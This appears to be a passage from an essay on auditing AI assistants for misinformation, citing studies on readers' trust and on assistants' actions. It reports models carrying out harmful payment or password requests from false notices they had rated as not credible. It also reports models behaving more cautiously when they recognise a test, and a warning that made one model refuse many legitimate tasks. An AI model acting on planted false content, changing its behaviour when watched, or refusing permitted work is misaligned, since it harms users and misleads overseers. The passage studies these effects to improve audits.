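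Researchers who test an assistant on newly written falsehoods need to check that they are false, because a model instructed to write misinformation may not have done so. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models separated genuine information from archived falsehoods much better than from newly generated "misleading" stories. But when two people checked 150 of the new stories, they found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false. Even a good judge of truth would have rated most of those stories nearly as highly as the genuine information.

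A questionnaire about trust can miss an effect that appears in readers' behaviour. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and Röggla (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust in the questionnaire, but both kinds led people to check sources more. A test with readers should therefore record whether they open the source, and give them a choice with some consequence, such as which of two products to take home.

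The same mistake is possible with assistants that act for a user. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models false notices containing requests for things such as payments or passwords. Each model first rated how credible a notice was, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools. Even when the models rated a notice 3 or lower out of 7, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. An audit based only on the ratings would have made the models look much safer than they were.

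A test of actions also has to include legitimate requests. A simple warning cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 89% to 48%. If one notice in 100 is false, the warning meets the earlier condition for being worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least about 185 times as bad as a refused legitimate one. That may be true of a large bank transfer, but not of a calendar update.

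Measuring belief only straight after reading misses later changes. After a few weeks, readers may remember the claim about the spray better than the warning (the sleeper effect), and they may also have become worse at judging sources for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without its help had fallen by 15.3%. The researchers had removed in advance the items that the AI misjudged, so the immediate gain is probably larger than an ordinary assistant would provide. A delayed test also needs a group that never used the assistant, since performance can fall over a month for other reasons, such as boredom. If a fifth of readers don't return,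 each cell must start with about 740 readers to keep the 590 it needs.

A model may be more careful when it recognises a test, and some audits are easy to recognise. In the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, leaving out the request for a credibility rating raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. Ashkinaze and colleagues likewise found that models took a source's reliability into account more when they were first asked to rate it. Asking for a rating may be a useful safeguard in a finished product, but an audit that does so tests behaviour that users won't get. The audit's questions should sound like a parent's, mention nothing about reliability and arrive among ordinary requests. If the model's reasoning is visible, the auditor can also compare the answers in which it mentions being tested with the rest.

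Results also go out of date as models change. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared matched pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were better at recognising accurate claims but no better at favouring reliable sources. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, so that finding may no longer hold. An assistant can also change from one day to the next without a new model. Between the last two daily runs of the planted-page experiment, the assistant changed whether it cited the page, merely listed it or left it out for 14% to 18% of topics. An audit should record the date, the model version and the search settings, and ask each question several times. The developer should also keep some of the test pages private, because a later model trained on them may recognise the spray.
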